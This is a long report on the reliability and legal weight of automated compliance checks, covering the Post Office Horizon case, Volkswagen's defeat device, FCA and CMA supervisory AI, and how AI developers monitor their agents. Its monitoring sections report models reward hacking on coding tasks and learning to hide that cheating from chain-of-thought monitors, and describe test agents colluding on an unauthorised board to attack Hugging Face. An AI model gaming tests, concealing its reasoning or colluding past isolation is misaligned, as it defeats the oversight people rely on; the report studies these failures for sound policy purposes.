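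The presumption that computers work correctly spares courts from needing an expert to testify in each of the many routine cases, such as driving offences, that rely on computer evidence. It works badly when the defendant can't get the information she needs to challenge it. A subpostmaster could say that she hadn't taken the money, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs. A judge who assumed that she was hiding a theft would have had no technical record to suggest otherwise.

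Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for the change in the law, and that prosecutors then secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. According to Computer Weekly's *CW@60*, the case came to public attention through press reports in 2009, MPs' interest and a campaign led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates. Bates and about 550 others sued the Post Office. The High Court examined Horizon's faults in detail and ruled in December 2019 that they could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

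Lloyd writes in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Many more lost money without going to court. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in compensation by 30 September 2026.

The presumption is still in force despite all this. The government consulted on it from January to April 2025, and suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, including evidence from accounting systems, fraud detectors and AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The reform would presumably cover a validator's results.

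In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Under the text in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle criminal cases. He also relayed the minister's account that other countries have stricter requirements and that in Germany, for example, systems must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, which in Arbuthnot's view left an "absurdity" in place for now (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

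The minister's route has not yet produced a change either. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, cover matters such as arrest warrants and domestic abuse but not the reliability of computer evidence. The presumption therefore still appears to be in force in late 2026.

Abolishing the presumption might not be enough. Some branches used an earlier accounting program, Capture, between 1992 and 2000, and the consultancy Kroll concluded in 2024 that it was also likely to be faulty. For nearly all of that time, section 69 required prosecutors to show that their computer evidence was sound. In March 2026, the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal and the Post Office was opposing the appeal, according to a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief. If the Capture convictions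 turn out to be wrong, a formal duty to prove reliability did not prevent them. In the same debate, another peer asked how someone accused because of a software fault could make her case without proper access to the system, which neither section 69 nor the presumption guarantees.

### Cars that recognised the test

The American emissions test that Volkswagen's diesel cars had to pass worked much like an automated validator, though it was not fully automated. A car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds, while instruments measured its exhaust. If the result was under the limit, the car passed.

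Volkswagen's engine software could recognise when a car was being tested for emissions on rollers. It used signals such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves during such a test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests but less on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. The team connected portable instruments to the exhaust pipes of three cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and a Volkswagen Passat at 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit, except in some hilly driving. But both Volkswagens passed the official test in the laboratory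 of California's air regulator.

Hills, heavy loads and hard acceleration can all raise emissions, so the gap between the laboratory and the road didn't prove fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, but the BMW's results under similar conditions made this less convincing. After the team published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen recalled the cars and updated their software, but the Californian regulator retested them and still found excessive emissions. American regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, about seven years after the first of these cars had gone on sale, and later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

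The road measurements didn't follow the official procedure, which is why they exposed the cars. Another laboratory repeating that procedure would have passed the cars again.

### Three kinds of failure

The four cases went wrong in three ways. In Robodebt and much of MiDAS, someone had encoded the rule wrongly. Horizon applied a sensible rule to faulty data, and prosecutors and courts trusted its output without giving the accused a practical way to contest it. At Volkswagen, the test measured the exhaust correctly, but the company had adapted its cars to the test.

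A wrongly encoded rule is the easiest of these to find in advance, because it gives the wrong answer in every case of the same type. Officials could have found the fault in Robodebt before launch by testing it on the case of one student with uneven earnings and a known entitlement. A reviewer could also have found it by reading the formula. A language-model judge has no formula to read, and if it treated a yearly average as proof of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, its explanation might be so fluent that a reviewer would miss the mistake. Testing the judge on planted cases with known answers would still work, and would matter more than it did for Robodebt.

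Planted cases would have done less to protect the subpostmasters, because a sample of tests can easily miss a fault that affects only a few branches under unusual conditions. The person accused is often the first to know that the result is wrong, and she needs the logs to show it. Someone must also look for patterns in successful challenges. Australia's tribunal corrected individual debts for years while the department kept using the same calculation on everyone else.

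Adaptation calls for measurements that the monitored party doesn't expect. It is also the failure that victims are least likely to report. Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon produced false alarms, so thousands of people knew they had been wrongly accused and had reason to complain. When Volkswagen's cars falsely passed, drivers believed their cars were clean, and pedestrians couldn't tell which car had polluted the air. A false pass for the hiring program would also be hard for victims to notice, because rejected applicants don't know how it ranked them. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore learn much more about its validator's false alarms than about its false passes.

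### How much four failures can show

These four cases can't show how often automated checks fail, because governments set up inquiries after scandals and don't investigate validators that work well. The cases also leave out failures that no one has discovered, and false passes are probably common among those. They do show that serious faults can survive for years despite lawyers, auditors and courts, but a regulator can't use them to estimate the chance that its own validator has such a fault.

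These cases also don't show that people would have done better. In Michigan, the state reversed nearly half of the reviewed findings that involved staff, compared with 93% of those the computer made alone. The agency hadn't assigned cases to the two groups at random, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of cases that staff saw. In Gujarat, human auditors working under the old payment system passed about 65% of the readings that broke a limit.

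After Michigan returned fraud decisions to trained staff, it had trouble with the opposite error, missing possible fraud. Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) reports an audit finding that the state overpaid more than $6 billion after March 2020 on claims it should have flagged for review as potentially fraudulent. The pandemic brought an extraordinary surge of claims, so the figure is weak evidence of how staff perform in normal times. It does show that an agency can stop making automated accusations and still lose a great deal of money on claims it wrongly approves. A fair comparison of staff and software would have both decide the same cases independently, then check their decisions against evidence that neither had seen.

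## Automated supervision in use in 2025 and 2026

The automated checks in Australia and Michigan judged individuals who claimed benefits. Britain's financial regulator now wants AI agents to help supervise tens of thousands of companies. AI developers have also begun using AI to monitor the agents inside their own companies. Several of the regulators' tools are still in development, and published accuracy figures are scarce.

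### What British regulators are building

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. In 2028, it will also start checking that about 60,000 legal and accounting firms follow anti-money-laundering rules. That would nearly triple the number of firms it oversees, and its staff is unlikely to grow as much.

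Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), led a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The sixth of the seven recommendations in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) is that the FCA should itself adopt an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents carry out some steps of supervision. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that Mills said regulators need AI to keep up with the firms they oversee and called the situation "an arms race". In October 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, announced in a speech that the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator".

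The plans are at very different stages. The table includes tools from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition and consumer law.

| Tool | Task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FCA Handbook API | Give firms' software direct access to the FCA's rules | Running since August 2026 |
| FCA market agent | Supervise about 9,000 small firms that report trades in wholesale markets | In development |
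| FCA money-laundering tools | Help oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms | In development, for use from 2028 |
| FCA document review | Read documents that firms send in, to speed up decisions | Announced in 2026 |
| CMA Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool | Search data on public contracts for signs of a cartel | In use |
| CMA consumer agents | Detect harm to consumers on a large scale | In the plan for 2026–27 |

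The Handbook API is the only FCA tool in the table that is clearly running. It lets a firm's program look up a rule but doesn't check whether the firm complies. This makes compliance easier to automate, though the firm still has to work out what the rule requires.

### The FCA's market agent

The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day, and its staff search market data for abuse such as insider dealing. In June 2026, its chief executive, Rathi, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that the FCA was "exploring" AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up this work. By October, it was developing an AI agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

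The aim is to give supervisors more time for complex cases, according to an article in the National Law Review. The agent would presumably look at the data first and pass on whatever seems suspicious. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether it could also contact a firm or demand documents.

The FCA does not appear to have published an error rate for the agent, and at this volume even a very low one matters. If the agent flagged one row in a million, it would raise 1,000 flags a day, and reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 70 people working full time. The agent will therefore have to combine many rows into a few cases. Even if it gave each of the 9,000 firms only one verdict per trading day, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the compliant ones would produce about nine false alarms a day, or more than 2,000 a year.

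The FCA could measure the error rate before deploying the agent by running it on old data and counting how many known cases of abuse it finds. But the known cases are only those that staff found at the time, so if the agent found abuse that staff had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm unless somebody investigated again.

Trade reports are better evidence than most of what a validator reads. When two investment firms trade with each other, both generally have to report the trade, so one firm's report may reveal a trade that the other tries to hide. The hiring company's documentation has no second account to check it against. The FCA also wants more timely data from the firms it supervises. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an expected move from periodic returns to a continuous flow of structured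 data. That would help with outdated information but not with dishonest reports.

### What stays with staff

The Mills Review describes five levels of autonomy, named after the role that the person plays or the AI plays alongside her. For an FCA supervisor looking into a suspicious trader, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Operator: she uses AI as a tool, for example to search the trader's records.
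2. Collaborator: she and the AI plan the inquiry and carry it out together.
3. Consultant: the AI recommends opening an inquiry, and she decides.
4. Approver: the AI drafts a request for the trader's records and sends it once she authorises it.
5. Observer: the AI sends such requests itself, within agreed limits, and she monitors the results.

The review recommends that the FCA develop its own AI up to the consultant and approver levels but not to the observer level. Supervisors would still make the key decisions, oversee the AI and deal with firms. This cautious design gives a trader some protection against a false alarm, because a person has to agree before the FCA acts against the trader.

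It does less about false passes. Slaughter and May mention that agents would also triage firms' submissions, deciding which ones a supervisor should look at first. Suppose firms send in 10,000 documents and the agent recommends 500 for attention. If supervisors only have time for those 500, the agent has in effect passed the other 9,500, although no one authorised it to pass anything. The FCA could monitor this by having staff review a random sample of the documents that the agent ranked low.

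A regulator also has to decide how many flags it wants. The Mills Review says that the FCA will need to adjust its tolerances and "materiality thresholds" so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage innovation or reasonable risk-taking. An agent could easily notice thousands of small breaches that supervisors used to overlook. If the FCA pursued them all, firms would face stricter enforcement even though Parliament had not changed the rules.

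The FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and know how far they rely on a single model. It calls adding governance after deployment "the wrong way around". The same advice applies to the FCA's own agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. If the FCA's agent runs on the same model as many of the firms' agents, it may well miss the same problems.

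### Searching for cartels and suspicious trades

The CMA's tool scans data on public tenders for patterns that may indicate a bid-rigging cartel. In such a cartel, companies that should compete for a public contract agree in advance who will win it, and the others submit bids that are too high to succeed. This can leave traces, such as companies that win in turn or losing bids that are suspiciously alike.

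Such patterns can have innocent causes. Three road builders may take turns winning because each is too busy to bid seriously while it has a contract. The tool's flags can therefore justify an investigation but can't settle whether the companies broke the law. The CMA says that its use of advanced technology "complements, rather than replaces, established legal and economic analysis". It does not seem to have published how many of the tool's flags correctly identified cartels.

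The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) divides the work in a similar way. Its Analysis and Detection Center searches trading data for patterns such as improbable success across many different shares, and its staff investigate what it finds. The SEC often credits the centre when it announces charges, which is good evidence that the searches lead to real cases. But the announcements leave out traders whom staff investigated and cleared, so nobody can use them to calculate how many flags are right. They also can't include insider dealing that the searches missed.

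Another CMA project, the Internet Lab, may be a more promising model for checking AI products. It simulates a consumer's journey through a company's website and records the evidence, so the CMA sees what a customer would see rather than what the company chose to put in a file. A regulator could use the same method to send pairs of invented applications through the hiring program. The planned consumer agents could make such tests much cheaper, though the CMA would have to make sure that websites couldn't recognise its agents and treat them better than real customers.

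### How developers watch their own agents

AI developers need monitors because a coding agent inside the company can delete files or copy confidential data in seconds, long before an auditor would look. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Madhulika Srikumar works at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Vinh Nguyen at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

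They argue that nobody yet has mature tools for monitoring agents at the scale companies now deploy them. They report that the share of agents' tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or making a payment, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. More of an agent's mistakes can therefore do damage before a person reads about them. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a roadmap for monitoring the agents that write code and act on its internal systems. The company expects to need "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee them. Because the roadmap is only a plan, a regulator can't infer from it how many violations the monitors catch.

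Several figures describe a monitor's performance, and companies don't always report them together. Coverage is the share of the agents' activity that the monitor checks. The flag rate is the share of that activity it flags, and the miss rate is the share of violations in that activity that it fails to flag. A monitor that covers 90% of activity and misses 10% of the violations in it will catch about 81% of all violations, if violations are equally common in the activity it doesn't cover. They may be more common there, particularly if an agent has learned which actions get flagged.

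Monitoring everything AI agents do is difficult. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. Recording every reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would produce an impractical amount of data, and some of it would be held by other companies that don't share it.

Cybersecurity teams reduced a similar burden by recording samples of network traffic, such as one packet in every thousand. Sampling works well for measuring frequent events, but a one-in-a-thousand sample would miss a single disastrous action 99.9% of the time. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want companies to monitor high-stakes agents heavily and an agent that summarises meetings only lightly.

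Anthropic's classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, originally added about 23% to computing costs. The company reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags. For example, if the light check adds 0.5% and 2% of traffic goes on to a full analysis that would add 23% if run on everything, the total is 0.5% + 2% × 23%, or about 1%.

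But the full analysis can't catch violations that the light check doesn't send it. If each check caught 95% of the violations it saw, the pair would catch only about 90%. The arrangement is cheaper, but the 1% figure measures its cost, not how many violations it misses. Anthropic's classifiers also have a different task from a monitor that has to decide whether an agent has gone beyond its instructions.

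People still have to review the flags. According to a figure cited by Srikumar and Nguyen, 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, partly because they get thousands of alerts a day, many of them false alarms. When a bank's agent has turned down a client, the reviewer also needs to know enough about lending to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

### Reading what a model writes before it acts

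Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text along with the record of actions. Suppose a coding agent at the hiring company is about to delete a folder of complaints from applicants. The record of actions would contain only an ordinary command to delete a folder. In its reasoning, the agent may have written that the folder was a duplicate, or that the complaints would make the next audit harder to pass. A monitor that reads the reasoning might be able to stop the deletion in the second case. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report calls for this kind of monitoring.

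A monitor can catch much more misbehavior if it can read a model's reasoning as well as see its actions. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI, tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) on a model that cheated at programming tasks to get a high score without doing the work. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating. A monitor that could also read the model's reasoning caught 95%, even though it was weaker than the model it watched.

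The researchers also tried penalising the model during training whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor no longer detected it. Developers who want to keep using the chain of thought as evidence therefore have to avoid training the model to make its reasoning look better. Marino and Lane's Mechanic would have to avoid this kind of retraining too.

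Models also leave things out of their written reasoning without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and examined cases where a model used the hint to choose its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but a long task with many steps is harder to carry out without written planning, so a monitor probably has a better chance of noticing a complicated violation than a simple one. Even so, reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weak evidence that an agent did nothing wrong.

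Both experiments used models from early 2025, and the results may not hold for later ones. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, is harder to monitor. An unchanged monitor could therefore have a higher miss rate on a new model than the company measured on an earlier one. If the reasoning becomes less informative, developers will also have to rely more on monitoring actions.

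### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

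The victim made the break-in public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI's monitoring did not lead the company to contain the agents until a week after the attack had ended. A monitor meant to stop harmful actions has failed if containment comes that late, even if its logs contained everything needed to explain the attack afterwards.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

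Watching agents one at a time may not be enough. There were about 58 messages and files per agent, which a monitor might have read easily. A monitor reading one agent's trace could have seen that the agent was using a board it should not have had, but it would have had to compare traces to see that hundreds of agents had joined the same attack. A monitor for large groups of agents needs to look for patterns across them, much as the CMA looks for cartels by comparing bids from different companies.

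The incident also bears on an objection discussed by Srikumar and Nguyen, that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They answer that restrictions protect only against failures that somebody predicted. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, and a monitor could have served as a second line of defence when the isolation failed. But a monitor helps only if its alerts reach someone who can stop the agents in time. Combining restrictions with monitoring worked perfectly in the KNOX experiments, but success on 100 test cases doesn't show that it would work with 1,200 capable agents.

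In response, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After further incidents, it said in September that it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. These pauses reduced the risk while they lasted, and they suggest that OpenAI did not consider its existing controls sufficient for those models.

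### What a company's own figures can show

A developer can credibly report what its own monitor costs, how much activity it covers and what sorts of violation it has found, but counting flags can't establish the monitor's miss rate. If a company reports 40 violations among its agents in a year, those may be nearly all the violations that occurred or only a tenth of them.

A second source of reports makes it possible to estimate the total number of violations. Suppose the monitor finds 40 violations, and employees who haven't seen its flags find 20, including 10 that the monitor also found. The monitor then caught half of the violations that the employees found. If it caught the same share of all violations, there were about 80 in total, and both the monitor and the employees missed 30 of them. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations in lakes. The estimate is too low if some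 violations are so obvious that both sources find them, which is likely when the employees use an AI assistant similar to the monitor.

Planted violations give a more direct measure, but the company shouldn't choose them. Its engineers will tend to plant the kinds of misconduct they already know about, which are the kinds they built the monitor to catch. Few of them would have planted a conspiracy of 700 agents before July 2026. Outsiders could do better if the company lets them plant violations and read the logs.

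Regulators may also learn from near-misses, the failures that a firm stopped before they did serious harm. The FCA has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, and Legal 500 quotes Rusu calling near-miss reporting "a regulatory priority". Comparing many firms' reports could reveal a fault that each firm had taken for an isolated mistake. But a firm can report only the near-misses it noticed, so the firm with the worst monitor may well send the fewest reports.

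## What legal weight an automated verdict should carry and who answers for it

Reports of near-misses help a regulator decide where to look. The law must also specify what legal effect a single verdict has on the company concerned. If a validator reports that the hiring program's training data break the AI Act, the regulator could open an investigation or fine the company immediately. If the validator passes the program, the pass could have no legal effect, or it could prevent rejected applicants from suing.

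### Five legal effects, from weak to strong

| Legal effect | What follows from the verdict | Most harmful error | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | An investigator decides whether to look further | False pass | Staff review a random sample of files without flags |
| Evidence | A court weighs a flag along with everything else it knows | False alarm | The accused can see the logs and error rates and test the program |
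| Rebuttable presumption | A firm that passed counts as compliant until someone proves otherwise | False pass | The regulator can inspect without the firm's permission |
| Safe harbour | Nobody can fine or sue a firm that passed | False pass | Passes expire, and a firm that misled the program loses its protection |
| Automatic sanction | The program imposes a fine or a ban | False alarm | The rule leaves nothing to judge, and a person hears appeals before the penalty applies |

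When a flag serves as evidence, how much it proves depends on how common violations are. If a validator wrongly flags 1% of compliant systems and misses 1% of violations, 67% of its flags are right when 2% of systems break the rule, but only 17% are right when 0.2% do. A civil court that asks only whether a violation is more likely than not might accept a flag alone in the first case, but not in the second. A court that hears only that the validator is "99% accurate" can't tell which case it has. Other evidence can strengthen a weak flag enough to meet the standard, provided it doesn't come from a similar validator.

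A presumption decides who loses when neither side can prove its case. In the Horizon cases, it worked against subpostmasters, who couldn't get access to the error logs. A presumption of compliance puts the burden of proof on the regulator, even though the firm holds the files. That is reasonable only if the regulator can inspect those files at any time.

If a safe harbour makes a validator's pass conclusive, an applicant loses her case even if she proves that the hiring program ranked her low because of a fault the validator missed. If the vendor's contract also disclaims responsibility for wrong verdicts, nobody compensates her. A law that protects the firm could make the vendor liable instead, which would give the vendor a strong reason to look for false passes.

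The more a pass protects a firm, the more the firm will pay for a false one. In the back-check example, the gain from a false report was 10,000 and the penalty was 200,000, so 5% of verdicts had to be re-examined. If a pass also blocks lawsuits and the firm would pay 100,000 for a false one, the share rises to 50%. The regulator could keep the share at 5% by raising the penalty to 2 million, but only if the operator could pay it.

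Automatic sanctions are appropriate when their consequences are small and reversible. If C-Trace wrongly blocks a marketing e-mail, the shop can send it an hour later. A fraud finding like those in Michigan does damage that a later correction can't fully undo, so a person should examine the evidence first.

### Delaying a law until a tool exists

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a law could include an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps the law from taking effect until software can handle compliance. Their example is a law that would fine anyone who exports the weights of certain dangerous AI models without permission. It would cover models whose training compute cost more than $10 million and that would help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology engineer a pathogen. Compared with using the internet alone, the model must either raise that person's chance of success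 by 50% or halve the cost.

Experts now test for this largely by hand, which a large developer can afford but a small one may not. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated tool meets four conditions:

- It can determine whether the law covers a model.
- It wrongly flags at most 1% of the models outside the law and wrongly clears at most 1% of those inside it.
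- Every affected firm can use it on fair terms for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

O'Keefe and Frazier put the numbers in brackets to show that lawmakers could choose others. The trigger's main attraction is that it limits cost. Many AI laws and bills apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power, which ensures that the regulated firms are rich but doesn't limit what they pay. With the trigger, a test would cost at most 0.1% of the cheapest training run the law covers. Software companies would also know from the clause that such a tool will have a market.

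O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the trigger could come too late, because a dangerous model may arrive before a tool that can recognise it. They say the trigger's merits depend on whether lawmakers worry more about regulating too early or too late. For models that help people make pathogens, regulating too late seems much worse, since nobody can recall weights once they have spread. Lawmakers could set a deadline after which the law takes effect even without a tool, but firms would then lose the guarantee of low compliance costs.

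The condition on error rates may also be impossible to verify in this example. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would have to see it catch about 300 of them in a row. Probably nobody has 300 different models known to help amateurs engineer pathogens, and building them for the test would itself be dangerous. The clause leaves the finding to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", so the Secretary could accept weaker evidence. Developers who oppose the law could then argue, truthfully, that no tool has met the condition.

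Setting the same limit for both errors is also odd because their consequences differ so much. Suppose the tool tests 500 models and five of them are dangerous. With both error rates at 1%, it will flag about ten models, half of them wrongly, and there is a 5% chance that it clears at least one dangerous model. Five unnecessary expert reviews are acceptable, but a 5% chance of missing a model that helps people make pathogens is too high, so the limit on false passes should be far stricter. However, a limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 dangerous test models instead of 300.

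Costs are hard to measure too. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that officials would struggle to define how far a tool reduces costs, and even more to predict what real firms would save. The $10,000 covers one test, so a firm that tests 20 versions of a model would pay $200,000, plus the wages of the engineers who prepare them.

These problems are smaller for routine duties. If a law required developers to keep logs in a certain format, a regulator could easily produce thousands of correct and faulty logs, measure a tool's error rates on them, and wait another year if the tool wasn't ready. The trigger therefore seems best suited to laws whose delay would do little harm, unlike laws on pathogens.

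### Approved tools as a defence

A regulator that can recognise a reliable tool could also reward firms for using it. O'Keefe and Frazier describe three possible rewards. Inspectors could visit such firms less often or less intrusively. In enforcement proceedings, a firm could receive a rebuttable presumption that it complied while it used the tool. Or a statute could treat proper use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits.

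O'Keefe and Frazier say a firm should lose the protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information or knowingly manipulated the tool. They would also require that the tool resist manipulation and that regulators be confident it makes products safer in use. Because they worry that a few vendors could charge high prices, they suggest that regulators might approve tools only when several vendors offer good ones.

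The condition about misleading information is sensible but hard to enforce. If the hiring company leaves a log of complaints out of its file, the tool will pass the file and inspectors will visit the company less often, even though a visit is the most likely way to discover the missing log. A regulator should therefore keep inspecting some of the protected firms at random, however good the tool is.

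If a regulator approves several vendors, firms will look for the most lenient one, and AIReg-Bench showed that a tool's overall accuracy doesn't reveal how lenient it is. The regulator could limit this problem by setting a maximum false-pass rate for each tool, or by choosing which approved tool each firm must use.

On present evidence, only the first reward, reduced inspections, seems justified for a language-model judge. A regulator can restore normal inspections as soon as it finds a fault in the tool, but an applicant who has lost her right to sue may never get it back. No published test has measured how language models perform on compliance files that firms wrote to deceive them. A rebuttable presumption is easier to defend for policy-as-code applied to attested logs.

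### What administrative law suggests

Lawyers have long experience of delegating decisions to experts they can't fully check. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems with US government agencies. An agency knows more about its field than the Congress that created it or the courts that review it, but it may drift from its purpose, for instance if the industry it regulates captures it. Administrative law tries to let agencies use their expertise while keeping them to that purpose.

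When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must provide an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts expect very explicit permission for questions of major importance. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. People might have to set critical risk thresholds themselves, or closely instruct and oversee the AI system that does. This part of the analogy holds well for validators. A legislature could let a program decide whether a firm has registered its product but not whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Such limits are easier to enforce on software than on officials, because a program can't impose a fine if it has no access to the payment system.

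Agencies must also give reasons. Under hard look review, American courts check whether an agency considered the whole record and explained its decision, even if the judges can't tell whether the decision was right. The reasons must be the real ones, not justifications the agency made up afterwards. Caputo would ask the same of AI systems, and thinks that reading a model's chain of thought or examining its internal workings could eventually reveal more than people ever learn about an agency.

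That is optimistic at present, since a model's written reasoning often omits the real basis for its answer. But a regulator can test a validator's stated reason by running the validator again, whereas a court can't rerun an official's decision. Suppose the validator rejects the hiring company's file and cites missing salaries. The regulator can fill in the salaries, submit the file to the same version of the validator and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the missing salaries weren't the whole reason.

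The analogy is weakest where a validator wrongly passes a firm. Courts review only the cases that somebody brings, and a firm won't appeal a pass it didn't deserve. Courts also generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, as the US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). A regulator that copied administrative law would therefore correct many false alarms but hardly any false passes. To catch false passes, it would have to add back-checks, which courts don't ordinarily carry out.

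Caputo also recommends public participation. Before an American agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments. Turning a law into code is similar to adopting a rule, and a published draft of Robodebt's averaging formula would probably have drawn objections from people who had worked irregular hours.

For 40 years, American courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024. Caputo reads the decision as a judgment that agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight. If agencies no longer get this deference, validators shouldn't get it either on legal questions such as what counts as a "key design choice", though a court could still rely on a validator's count of missing salaries.

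Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law often doesn't fit the problems of AI. One important difference is that people who work at agencies can lose their jobs. A validator can't be penalized, so the law needs a person or company that can be held responsible for its verdicts.

### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give that role to licensed private regulators. Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. In their plan, the government decides what regulation should achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private organisations that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field must buy the services of one of these organisations, but it can choose which one and can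 switch.

Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators will build better tools, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems, though a private regulator could still write rules and inspect firms in the traditional way. Their plan therefore allows automated auditors, provided a licensed organisation answers for them. The government audits the private regulators' results and can suspend or revoke their licences. It might have to watch only five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

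Hadfield and Clark also use the example of biological weapons, but their timing is the reverse of O'Keefe and Frazier's. The government would announce a date by which developers of the most advanced models must hire a licensed red-teaming company. Experts would grant the first licences by judging whether a company's tests justify "high confidence" that a model doesn't help terrorists make biological toxins. More precise measures would follow as the experts learned more. The government wouldn't have to wait for a perfect tool, but the first licences would depend on expert opinion rather than measured error rates.

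Private regulators might be captured by their customers and help them cheat to keep their business. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger, but argue that private regulators wouldn't compete by being lenient, because each must achieve the government's goals to keep its licence. Competitors would also have a reason to expose a regulator that cheated.

Evidence from Gujarat suggests that the licence may not be enough. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who passed most of the readings that broke a limit. Random assignment was part of the package that fixed this, but regulatory markets depend on the freedom to switch, which random assignment would remove. A government could keep that freedom and pay for unannounced back-checks from a levy on the industry. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, because Duflo and colleagues didn't test it separately.

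Much depends on whether the government can measure the result. If the cars under one private regulator would normally have 1,000 accidents a year, chance alone would typically move the number by about 3%, so a 20% rise would stand out. Biological attacks are so rare that officials would learn almost nothing about the quality of the tests from a year without one. Hadfield and Clark also warn that two or three AI developers can't support several competing regulators, and only a small number of companies train the most advanced models. Hiring software is a better candidate for private regulation, because many firms sell it and an official can compare how often it shortlists men and women.

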